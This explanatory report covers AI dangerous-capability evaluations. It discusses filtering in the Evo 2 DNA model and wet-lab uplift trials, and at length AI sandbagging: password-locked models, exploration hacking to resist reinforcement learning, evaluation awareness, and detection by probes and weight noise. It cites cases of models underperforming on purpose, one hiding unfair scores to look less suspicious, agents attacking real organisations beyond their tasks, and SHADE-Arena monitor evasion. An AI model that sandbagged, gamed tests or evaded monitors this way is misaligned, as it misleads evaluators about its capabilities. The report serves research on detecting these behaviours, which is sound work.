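These results come from small models and multiple-choice questions, which can be misleading. On the original version of the biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them. They acknowledge that stronger attacks might recover more, so their results give only a lower bound on the worst case. The results also don't show that filtering would protect a much larger model, which may work out missing facts from related ones.

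### Fine-tuning models of DNA

Filtering has held up less well in some tests of biological models, which are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for this open-weight DNA model. The model did badly at predicting how mutations affect such viruses, and its low score served as evidence that it had learned little about them.

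Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how easily fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on related viruses and measured how well it predicted the DNA of a species left out of that training. After 50 training steps, which took less than one processor-hour, it predicted that species' DNA about as well as harmless sequences like those in its original training data.

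Training helped less with viruses more distantly related to those in the training data. When the researchers held back a whole genus, the next larger biological grouping, from training, 1,000 steps improved performance only partially in one virus family. In another family, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement. An attacker would therefore need training data from viruses fairly closely related to the one of interest.

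Wei and colleagues also compared Evo 2's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. Fine-tuning raised the average rank correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. A simple statistical tool applied to Evo 2's internal signals reached 0.159 without fine-tuning. An evaluator who looked only at the original model's outputs would therefore have underestimated what it contained.

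The same tool reached a correlation of about 0.10 when the researchers applied it to an ordinary language model not trained on DNA sequences, so some of the signal may not depend on knowing about genomes. A correlation of 0.164 is also weak, since it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the rankings. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model's abilities remain limited and that an attacker could not readily exploit them. Fine-tuning showed that the filter was easy to partly undo, but the model was not yet good enough at the task for this to pose much danger.

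## Can a model hide its ability from the evaluators?

A model can score low because it refused, ran out of tokens or was trained on filtered data. It could also score low on purpose. *AI Sandbagging*, a 2024 paper by van der Weij and colleagues, defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, evaluators want to know whether a model could do a dangerous task if it tried. They can't learn this from the score of a model that isn't trying.

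Refusals are easier to deal with than sandbagging, because evaluators can see them and switch to a helpful-only model. A sandbagging model appears to cooperate, and its mistakes may look like those of a model that lacks the skill. Evaluators can sometimes detect sandbagging when a model scores below chance. Random guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right, so a model that gets only 5% right on a long test probably knows many of the answers it avoids.

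Developers could cause sandbagging by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training a model not to refuse might remove only its explicit refusals and leave it underperforming without saying so. Developers can also lower a model's performance deliberately. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the system card for Anthropic's Fable model described a classifier that would detect certain kinds of AI development and silently degrade the model's behaviour. An outsider who tested such a model on AI research might get a low score that reflects the developer's choice rather than any strategy of the model's.

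### Recognising a test

A model that recognizes when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) could deliberately underperform only on tests (selective sandbagging). Without this awareness, a model would have to underperform everywhere to hide an ability, and its developers would probably notice and train it to do better.

Recent models often seem able to recognise tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos Preview could probably tell that some of its tests were evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded, though Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour. The card also describes preliminary evidence that the model sometimes takes account of a grader without mentioning it, so a search of its written reasoning could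 miss some cases.

A model that recognises a test might sandbag, try harder, act more cautiously or carry on as before. Researchers therefore need to know both whether models can recognise a test and what they do when they recognise one. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined these questions separately in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research, and also analysed how well the models distinguished tests from real use.

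Researchers can look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by comparing a model's capability scores with and without awareness that it is being evaluated. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 includes an experiment that inhibits the model's internal representations of being evaluated. If a model scored higher on a biology or hacking test when researchers did this, sandbagging would be one plausible explanation.

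### Early experiments

Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could be prompted to do badly on dangerous-capability tests while doing as well as usual on harmless ones. They also fine-tuned models on artificial data to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The models then hid their knowledge on the WMDP benchmark, which was not in that data. In another experiment, they trained Llama 3 70B to imitate Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

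These results show that a dishonest developer could prepare a model to pass a safety test. They provide little evidence about whether a model would underperform without such instructions or training.

### AISI's auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well evaluators could catch a model prepared in this way. A red team built five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

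Two of the five models were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on capture-the-flag puzzles. The other three did not hide their ability, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to cause false alarms.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, identifying Oak as a sandbagger. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each honest model, and the only model it recommended deploying was Cedar, which was sandbagging. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its probabilities.

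Transcripts misled the blue team about both models that were hiding their ability and honest ones. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned them from a weaker model. An automated reviewer accused one honest model partly because its score of 49.9% seemed suspiciously average. Another honest model was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with added layers that did nothing. The team already had Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted reference and expected the padded copy to be more capable, so the copy's ordinary failures looked deliberate.

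Prompting was no better at detecting sandbagging. The blue team had expected the right prompt to raise a sandbagging model's score more than an honest model's, but Cedar, a sandbagging model, improved less than some honest models. Even prompts unrelated to the task sometimes raised honest models' scores.

The most promising method in this phase used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals. The blue team trained the probes to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, and they gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But they also reacted to double negatives in an honest model and did not work on Oak. The team did not trust them enough to change its verdict.

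### One demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each test, it chose one problem the model found hard and trained the model many times on a correct solution written by a stronger Claude model. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, and the team identified it. The team also cleared one honest model but became less sure about Oak, so it finished with two correct answers out of five.

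After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a capture-the-flag puzzle, which there had not been time to do during the game. Oak's success rate rose by about 35 percentage points. Giving Oak its password raised the rate by only 13 points, so the gain from training greatly overstated how much ability Oak had been hiding.

An improvement after training is poor evidence that a model was sandbagging, because honest models also improved. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. On a tic-tac-toe test, most models reached almost 100% after training because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

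Evaluators who only want to know what a model can do have an easier job, because they just have to decide whether the training taught the model the skill, not whether the model was sandbagging.

The demonstration had to come from the right task. Training on a different test recovered much of Cedar's ability, but this doesn't work on a model that underperforms on only one kind of task. Training the sandbagging models not to refuse did not improve their performance at all. Biology evaluators therefore need correct solutions to the dangerous task or a very similar one, and these may be hard to get.

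The game probably made detection harder than it would be for a model that reasons its way to sandbagging, because the red team had trained Cedar and Oak to underperform without such reasoning. In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest models. Removing the behaviour may have been unusually easy, though, as with other password-locked models. The tests also had clear right answers. The two games together involved only ten models and one blue team, so the results cannot give a reliable detection rate.

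The Decoder reports that in a later experiment, training removed sandbagging only when the model could not tell training from deployment, so the two need identical prompts, settings and background information.

### Resisting reinforcement learning

A model could defeat reinforcement learning by avoiding the actions that would succeed, which is known as exploration hacking.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could work with GRPO, a common training algorithm. The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO reinforces whatever the model did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, GRPO can reinforce that attempt, but if all eight get the same score, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

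The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, to resist in this way. In one experiment, they imitated the biosecurity part of OpenAI's gpt-oss study on a smaller scale. The model answered WMDP biology questions using a simulated search tool. The researchers first trained it to underperform whenever a tag in the prompt marked the question as an evaluation, then tried to raise its accuracy with reinforcement learning.

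The original Qwen model improved with and without the tag. The resistant model improved without the tag but became less accurate with it, even though the training rewarded correct answers. The same happened on text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. An evaluator who saw only the tagged results might have concluded that even direct training could not make the model better at biology.

On a coding benchmark, the original model passed about 65% of the test cases. The resistant model did as well in ordinary use but passed only about 20% when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning failed to raise the lower figure when the model had received 180 steps of training to resist, but it did raise the figure for a version that had received only 40.

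Reinforcement learning restored normal performance much more easily when the researchers had only told a model to underperform than when they had trained it to. On a test of writing efficient code for graphics processors, the model told to underperform returned to normal within 100 training steps, while the model trained to underperform kept doing so for more than 500.

Reinforcement learning had been better at recovering hidden ability in some of Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. Those models imitated a weaker model that still succeeded sometimes, so there were some successes to reward. Jang and colleagues' models followed deliberate strategies for underperforming. These models were less able to resist training on tasks with partial credit, where different attempts earn different scores, so evaluators can make reinforcement learning more reliable by rewarding partial progress.

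The experiments used one family of fairly small models and one training algorithm. The researchers needed many tries to produce models that reliably resisted training. A stronger training method might have recovered more of the hidden ability, and a larger model might resist better.

A more speculative possibility is gradient hacking, in which a model protects its goals by manipulating how the training algorithm changes its parameters. Exploration hacking is simpler because the model only has to control what it does during training. Redwood Research worries more about ordinary weaknesses of fine-tuning than about gradient hacking.

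### What exposed the resistant models

Jang and colleagues' models were fairly easy to detect. On the coding test, GPT-5 mini could reliably distinguish them from weaker honest models by reading only their final code and a short justification. Jang and colleagues' models also discussed their underperformance in their written reasoning, so a monitor that could read that reasoning had even more evidence.

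Tice and colleagues proposed another detection method in 2024: adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Noise normally makes a model perform worse. But if the model is hiding its ability, a small amount of noise may disrupt whatever causes the hiding before destroying the ability itself, and the score rises.

Jang and colleagues tried this on the resistant coding model, adding noise to the part they had trained. As they increased the noise, the model's score fell steadily in ordinary use, but under the evaluation trigger it first rose and then fell, which exposed the hidden ability. The method also worked on the biology model.

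Noise was less convincing in AISI's study. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise to the models' internal signals while they ran. They judged that, with great effort, this might have worked nearly as well as training on a demonstration, but with false alarms. The false alarms may occur because noise can also raise the score of an honest model whose ability the original prompts had not fully brought out. A rise is still useful to an evaluator because it shows that the first score was too low. If the score doesn't rise, that is weaker evidence, because nobody has shown that noise reveals every kind of sandbagging.

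Supervised fine-tuning quickly undid the resistance. Jang and colleagues trained the biology model on 2,560 examples of good tool use, half of them with the evaluation tag. After ten training steps, its accuracy with the tag rose from 80% to 98%, matching that of a model that had never resisted. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test returned to the original model's level within 60 steps.

On the coding task, the researchers trained the model on only the good solutions from a smaller Qwen model. Even the more resistant version recovered fully after about 100 training steps. This is encouraging for evaluators who have no stronger model to copy from, provided they can tell which of the weaker model's answers are good.

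### Do unmodified models sandbag?

There is very little evidence that deployed models sandbag on dangerous-capability tests unless someone prompts or trains them to.

The clearest case comes from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected customers. In one transcript from an AI research test, the model had several submissions with unfairly high scores and chose a worse one to look less suspicious. It was hiding an illegitimate advantage, so the case does not show that it concealed a dangerous skill.

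Anthropic also searched for sandbagging by Claude Opus 4.6 in a random sample of 1,000 evaluation transcripts from the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained versions. Another Claude model graded the transcripts for signs of deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher read the ones it flagged. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6. Even if the grader missed nothing, finding no cases in 1,000 transcripts is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%. The grader could also miss sandbagging by a model like Cedar, whose transcripts looked innocent to a team that was searching for it.

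Jang and colleagues tested what could lead unmodified models to underperform. They gave the models questions from WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test in a simulated training run, varying how much information the prompt contained. The fullest prompt explained the training, encouraged strategic thinking and supplied a plan for underperforming. With this prompt, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

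When the prompt said only that the model was in training, models mostly answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid sharing harmful information. They rarely reasoned about how the training would change them. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers out of concern for safety will still get a capability score that is too low. Helpful-only training might remove this motive, but evaluators should check that it has removed the wrong answers as well as the refusals.

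In a more realistic version, twelve models had to find the information in files. A second model classified 17.9% of runs as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information and 23.3% when they contained the most. With 20 runs per model, that is 43 and 56 runs out of 240, a difference that chance could explain. Even the files with the least information described the training, and many models that reasoned about underperforming did not go on to do it. This may explain why 17.9% seems high for models that the researchers say do not do this spontaneously. The results show that some models can reason and act this way in a situation built to encourage it, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary evaluations.

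### Arguments that a model is not sandbagging

Redwood Research describes three kinds of evidence that could reassure a developer that a model is not hiding its ability, even if the developer has not fine-tuned it on the dangerous task. The model may be unable to think of a sandbagging strategy, its scores may fit the trend of earlier models, or its strengths and weaknesses may look normal.

The first argument is weaker now than when Redwood made it. Redwood judged that language models at the time could barely do the necessary reasoning, and not reliably. Jang and colleagues' audit suggests that several newer models can do it when they have enough information about their situation.

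Anthropic makes a narrower version of the argument for Mythos Preview. The model does better on complex tasks when it writes out its reasoning. Replacing that reasoning with a paraphrase did not harm its performance on mathematics, so the text does not seem to contain a hidden code. Anthropic therefore expects that a calibrated sandbagging strategy would leave traces, but acknowledges that subtle sandbagging may not need much step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic also found that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward system in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and does not know whether this affected what the model writes.

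The trend argument gives mixed results for Mythos Preview. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic considers this a plausible improvement and doubts the model could have matched the trend on purpose. On two other tests, keeping a password secret and taking an action at a specified low rate, Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6.

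Anthropic called this surprising but thought sandbagging unlikely. In transcripts from the second test, Mythos Preview tended to second-guess itself whenever its method required it to act, which suggested a simpler explanation. AISI has also found that such drops are common, so a single drop is weak evidence of sandbagging, and a drop caused by sandbagging might not stand out.

The third argument is that models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, and crude sandbagging breaks this pattern. Redwood adds that if a sandbagging model underperforms on only a few tasks, its weakness there looks odd, and if it underperforms on many, ordinary training is likely to correct it. In the auditing game, the blue team became suspicious of Oak, which underperformed on one kind of task. But Cedar underperformed on many tasks and looked normal, because it had copied the profile of a real model.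 Redwood also says the argument is weak for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as fooling a probe.

### Fine-tuning on the dangerous task

In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined its tests of covert behaviour, but less confident than for earlier models. The company had tried many prompts on SHADE-Arena and tested a version of the model trained to refuse less. That version did slightly worse than the original, which made sandbagging through hidden refusals less likely. Anthropic had not fine-tuned the model on the task, so it could not rule out sandbagging for other motives.

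Anthropic left this out because training a model directly to evade the monitor could make it far better at evasion than the released model would be, and the score would then overstate the danger. Anthropic suggested instead training a secret, such as a hidden goal, into the model. Researchers could then test the model on realistic work without putting the secret in the prompt, where it might reveal that the task was a test.

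The following month, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 included a test that uses fine-tuning to elicit stealthy behaviour, which is a more direct check than prompting. But it cannot show whether the model is sandbagging on biology or hacking tasks, which would each need their own fine-tuning.

Such checks matter more if developers become less sure of their models' goals. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own, which would leave them little motive to sandbag strategically. A new Risk Report in August gave a less favourable rating for misalignment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

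Fine-tuning on the dangerous task can also miss sandbagging if there are too few tasks to train on. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains a model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the test tasks, the training never corrects the sandbagging.

Training on human demonstrations may also fail if the model can distinguish human-written text from its own. It could imitate the demonstrations in training but return to underperforming when it writes its own answers. Redwood suggests mixing human and model-written passages irregularly within each demonstration, so that the model cannot predict which kind comes next. Evaluators could also compare how well the model predicts good answers with how well it writes them. If its predictions keep improving but its written answers do not, the model may be underperforming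 deliberately.

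## Do biology tests predict help in a real laboratory?

Even if a model isn't holding back and answers difficult virology questions as well as an expert, a person using it to make a weapon still has to do the laboratory work. Written tests leave out most of that work, so a high score can overstate how much the model would help.

### What written tests leave out

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire mainly through practice. A novice can know that contamination ruins a cell culture and still contaminate one. The novice also needs equipment, the right materials and enough time to repeat steps that fail.

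Users also need to notice mistakes, both their own and the model's. An expert who gets bad advice can often tell that something is wrong and ask a better question. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that novices may lack the knowledge to do either. Benchmarks don't test for this problem because experts write the questions in technical language, which gives the model a clear description that a novice might be unable to provide.

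Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that a model's success at finding errors added to published procedures is not direct evidence that it can help a person whose experiment has failed. The mistake in such a test is always in the text, but a real experiment can fail even when the written procedure is correct, for example because a tube was mislabelled.

Test makers also tend to use clear-cut results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that benchmarks built on charts and images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. Its new benchmark instead uses raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks.

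### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues measured practical help directly in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

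The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference.

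There were some signs that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Those 21 results are not independent, though, because one person who gets further than the rest adds to the count at every step along the way.

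### What nine successes can show

The trial could not measure the effect of the models precisely because only nine people completed the core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, that interval corresponds to a success rate with models of between about 1.6% and 17%. The models might have made novices less likely to finish, for instance by leading them to spend weeks on a wrong approach, or they might have more than doubled the novices' chances. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

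The researchers had planned the trial for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that models help at all at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

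The estimate of 1.42 is for a single task. For the core sequence as a whole, the same analysis gave only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, whereas multiplying the gains on three tasks would give about 2.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that the average benefit was probably modest and that an increase of more than 2.6 times on a typical task was unlikely.

The size of an increase does not establish how much it would matter for public safety. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

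### The same models on written and computer-based tasks

Anyone who had looked only at benchmark scores would have expected the models to help much more than they did. According to METR (2026), o3, one of the models available in the trial, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It had also beaten the expert score on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them.

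Models from the same period also greatly helped novices with tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. With models, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use a model.

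That figure cannot be compared directly with the 1.42 from the laboratory, because it measures correct answers rather than completed physical tasks. But Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. The novices were therefore failing to use some of the models' ability even when no laboratory work was involved, so poor manual skill cannot fully explain the gap between benchmarks and practice.

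Earlier studies of written attack plans found less benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild improvement in accuracy, too small to be statistically significant. It also cites an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. These results are old, so they are weak evidence about current models.

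### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The laboratory trial seemed at first to show that practical skill was the main obstacle. In the DNA-assembly task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list before they did any physical work. Sixty people in the group with access to AI models requested materials, and according to the original analysis, 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed during the physical work.

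*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several materials, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, a success rate of 41% instead of 21%.

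Choosing the materials was a purely computational problem, so a better model could have solved it. If all 60 people had used the right materials and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and it covers only one of the three core tasks.

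Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect that new trials could show more uplift, but by November 2026 nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models to test this.

Current models still have trouble with some judgments that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a preprint from the company Gamow Labs, tests AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. The agents had to choose what to do next, and each answer was graded on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

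These scores probably understate how well the agents would do in ordinary work. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that an AI solver passed too easily, and agents could lose marks for different but sensible choices. They also found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice usually could not.

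### Arguments that the trial understates the danger

Novices may be the wrong people to test, because the same model might help a trained biologist more. A biologist can check the model's advice, ask precise questions and carry out the procedure. In METR's account of the trial, one of its co-authors argues that researchers should start designing trials with experts now. These trials will be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

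The novices also may not have got the best out of the models. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. A determined attacker with months to practise might close much of this elicitation gap. But Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the models more or uploaded more images did better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

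Models have also improved since the trial, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Other companies can build tools that make an existing model more useful. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Arguments that it overstates the danger

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, whereas an attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. The researchers simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to combine them into a single project. Even completing all three core tasks did not show that a participant could set up a laboratory or make a dangerous virus from start to finish.

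Written tests may overstate a model's practical help even more. A model gets credit for a correct answer even if the person asking could not recognise it, act on it or recover when the next step failed. A developer who treats each correct answer as practical help will therefore tend to overstate the danger, and this may or may not offset the effect of weak elicitation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether these evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk. METR is similarly unsure about laboratory trials, even though these trials are much closer to the real task.

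### What benchmarks can still tell a developer

For several years, developers could use benchmarks to help rule out serious risk, because a model that scored much worse than experts was unlikely to give a novice expert help in a laboratory. Models now outperform experts on most of the tests. Their high scores remove one reason for reassurance, but they don't show that the models can help someone make a weapon.

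Benchmarks can still show whether a new model has improved, as long as some questions remain hard. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. An average over all the questions could therefore understate the improvement on those tasks.

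More frequent laboratory trials would help show what these gains mean in practice. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $2.9 million to build LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use for each release. It sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. This schedule would work only if developers could tighten a model's safeguards when a later trial found a problem, which they cannot do once the weights are public.

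### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon with that potential.

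In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold. The tests suggested that the model could give specific, usable information and save even experts a lot of time. Anthropic therefore treats it as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the matching safeguards.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It found the model too weak at open-ended thinking and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts, though it thought the model might already be able to replace top experts in a few areas. It also thought the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and make that work more likely to succeed.

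The strongest evidence in favour of CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without an expert on plant disease outperformed all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Six teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the rankings were random, teams without an expert would take the top two places one time in five. The time saved is also an estimate, because no team worked without the model for comparison.

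In a separate exercise on chemical weapons, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model helped significantly, but the plans still faced practical obstacles that it could not overcome. Reviewers and participants in the chemical tests found that the model presented figures with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them. Telling these apart required recalculating the figures, which a trained chemist might manage but a novice probably could not.

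Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 included written plans, questions and computer-based design problems, but no trial in which people did laboratory work. Most of the human exercises used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. On a small fraction of the biology tasks, that version considered refusing or underperforming. Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the CB-2 threshold.

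These verdicts also depend on how Anthropic words the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company policies, records that an earlier version of CB-2 referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the current version, the test is whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. That is a different standard, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Anthropic already believes that Mythos 5 can help teams with ample resources.

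## Do cyber and autonomy tests match what agents do outside them?

Cyber tests resemble real attacks more closely than written biology tests resemble laboratory work. The agent types commands into working software, as an intruder would, and doesn't need a novice to carry out its advice. Autonomy tests are just as direct, because the agent does software work instead of answering questions about it. But evaluators still choose the tasks, build the networks and decide what counts as success, so a score can overstate or understate what agents do outside the tests.

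In the summer of 2026, developers and evaluators disclosed that agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks during cyber tests and attacked real organisations. These incidents are a rare chance to compare test results with what happened outside the tests.

### A simulated company network

In "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, an agent has to steal data from a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues describe the attack as having 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent starts with access to the network, so the simulation does not test whether it could break in from outside.

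*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens required no particular skill from the person running the agent and produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

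Counting steps can exaggerate how close a model is to finishing. The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated at the time that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for the whole range. The last ten steps therefore contained more than half the work. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.

Mythos Preview soon became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

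The increase from three successes to six could be chance, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, provides stronger evidence of improvement. In the earlier study, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. Within months, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so it would have been wrong to treat the earlier scores as a limit on what such models could do.

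### What the range leaves out

AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended networks. No security team is watching, so an agent can scan every machine or try one password after another without penalty. In a real company, the same actions might set off an alarm and get the agent locked out.

This difference could matter a great deal over a long attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent completes the range 60% of the time, and that on a defended network each of the 32 steps carries a 5% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack. The agent would go undetected through all 32 steps about 19% of the time (0.95^32), so its chance of finishing would fall from 60% to about 12%. A more careful agent might do better, but the undefended range gives it no reason to be careful. AISI says its results do not show how well these abilities would work against defended systems, and it is adding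 active defences to its tests.

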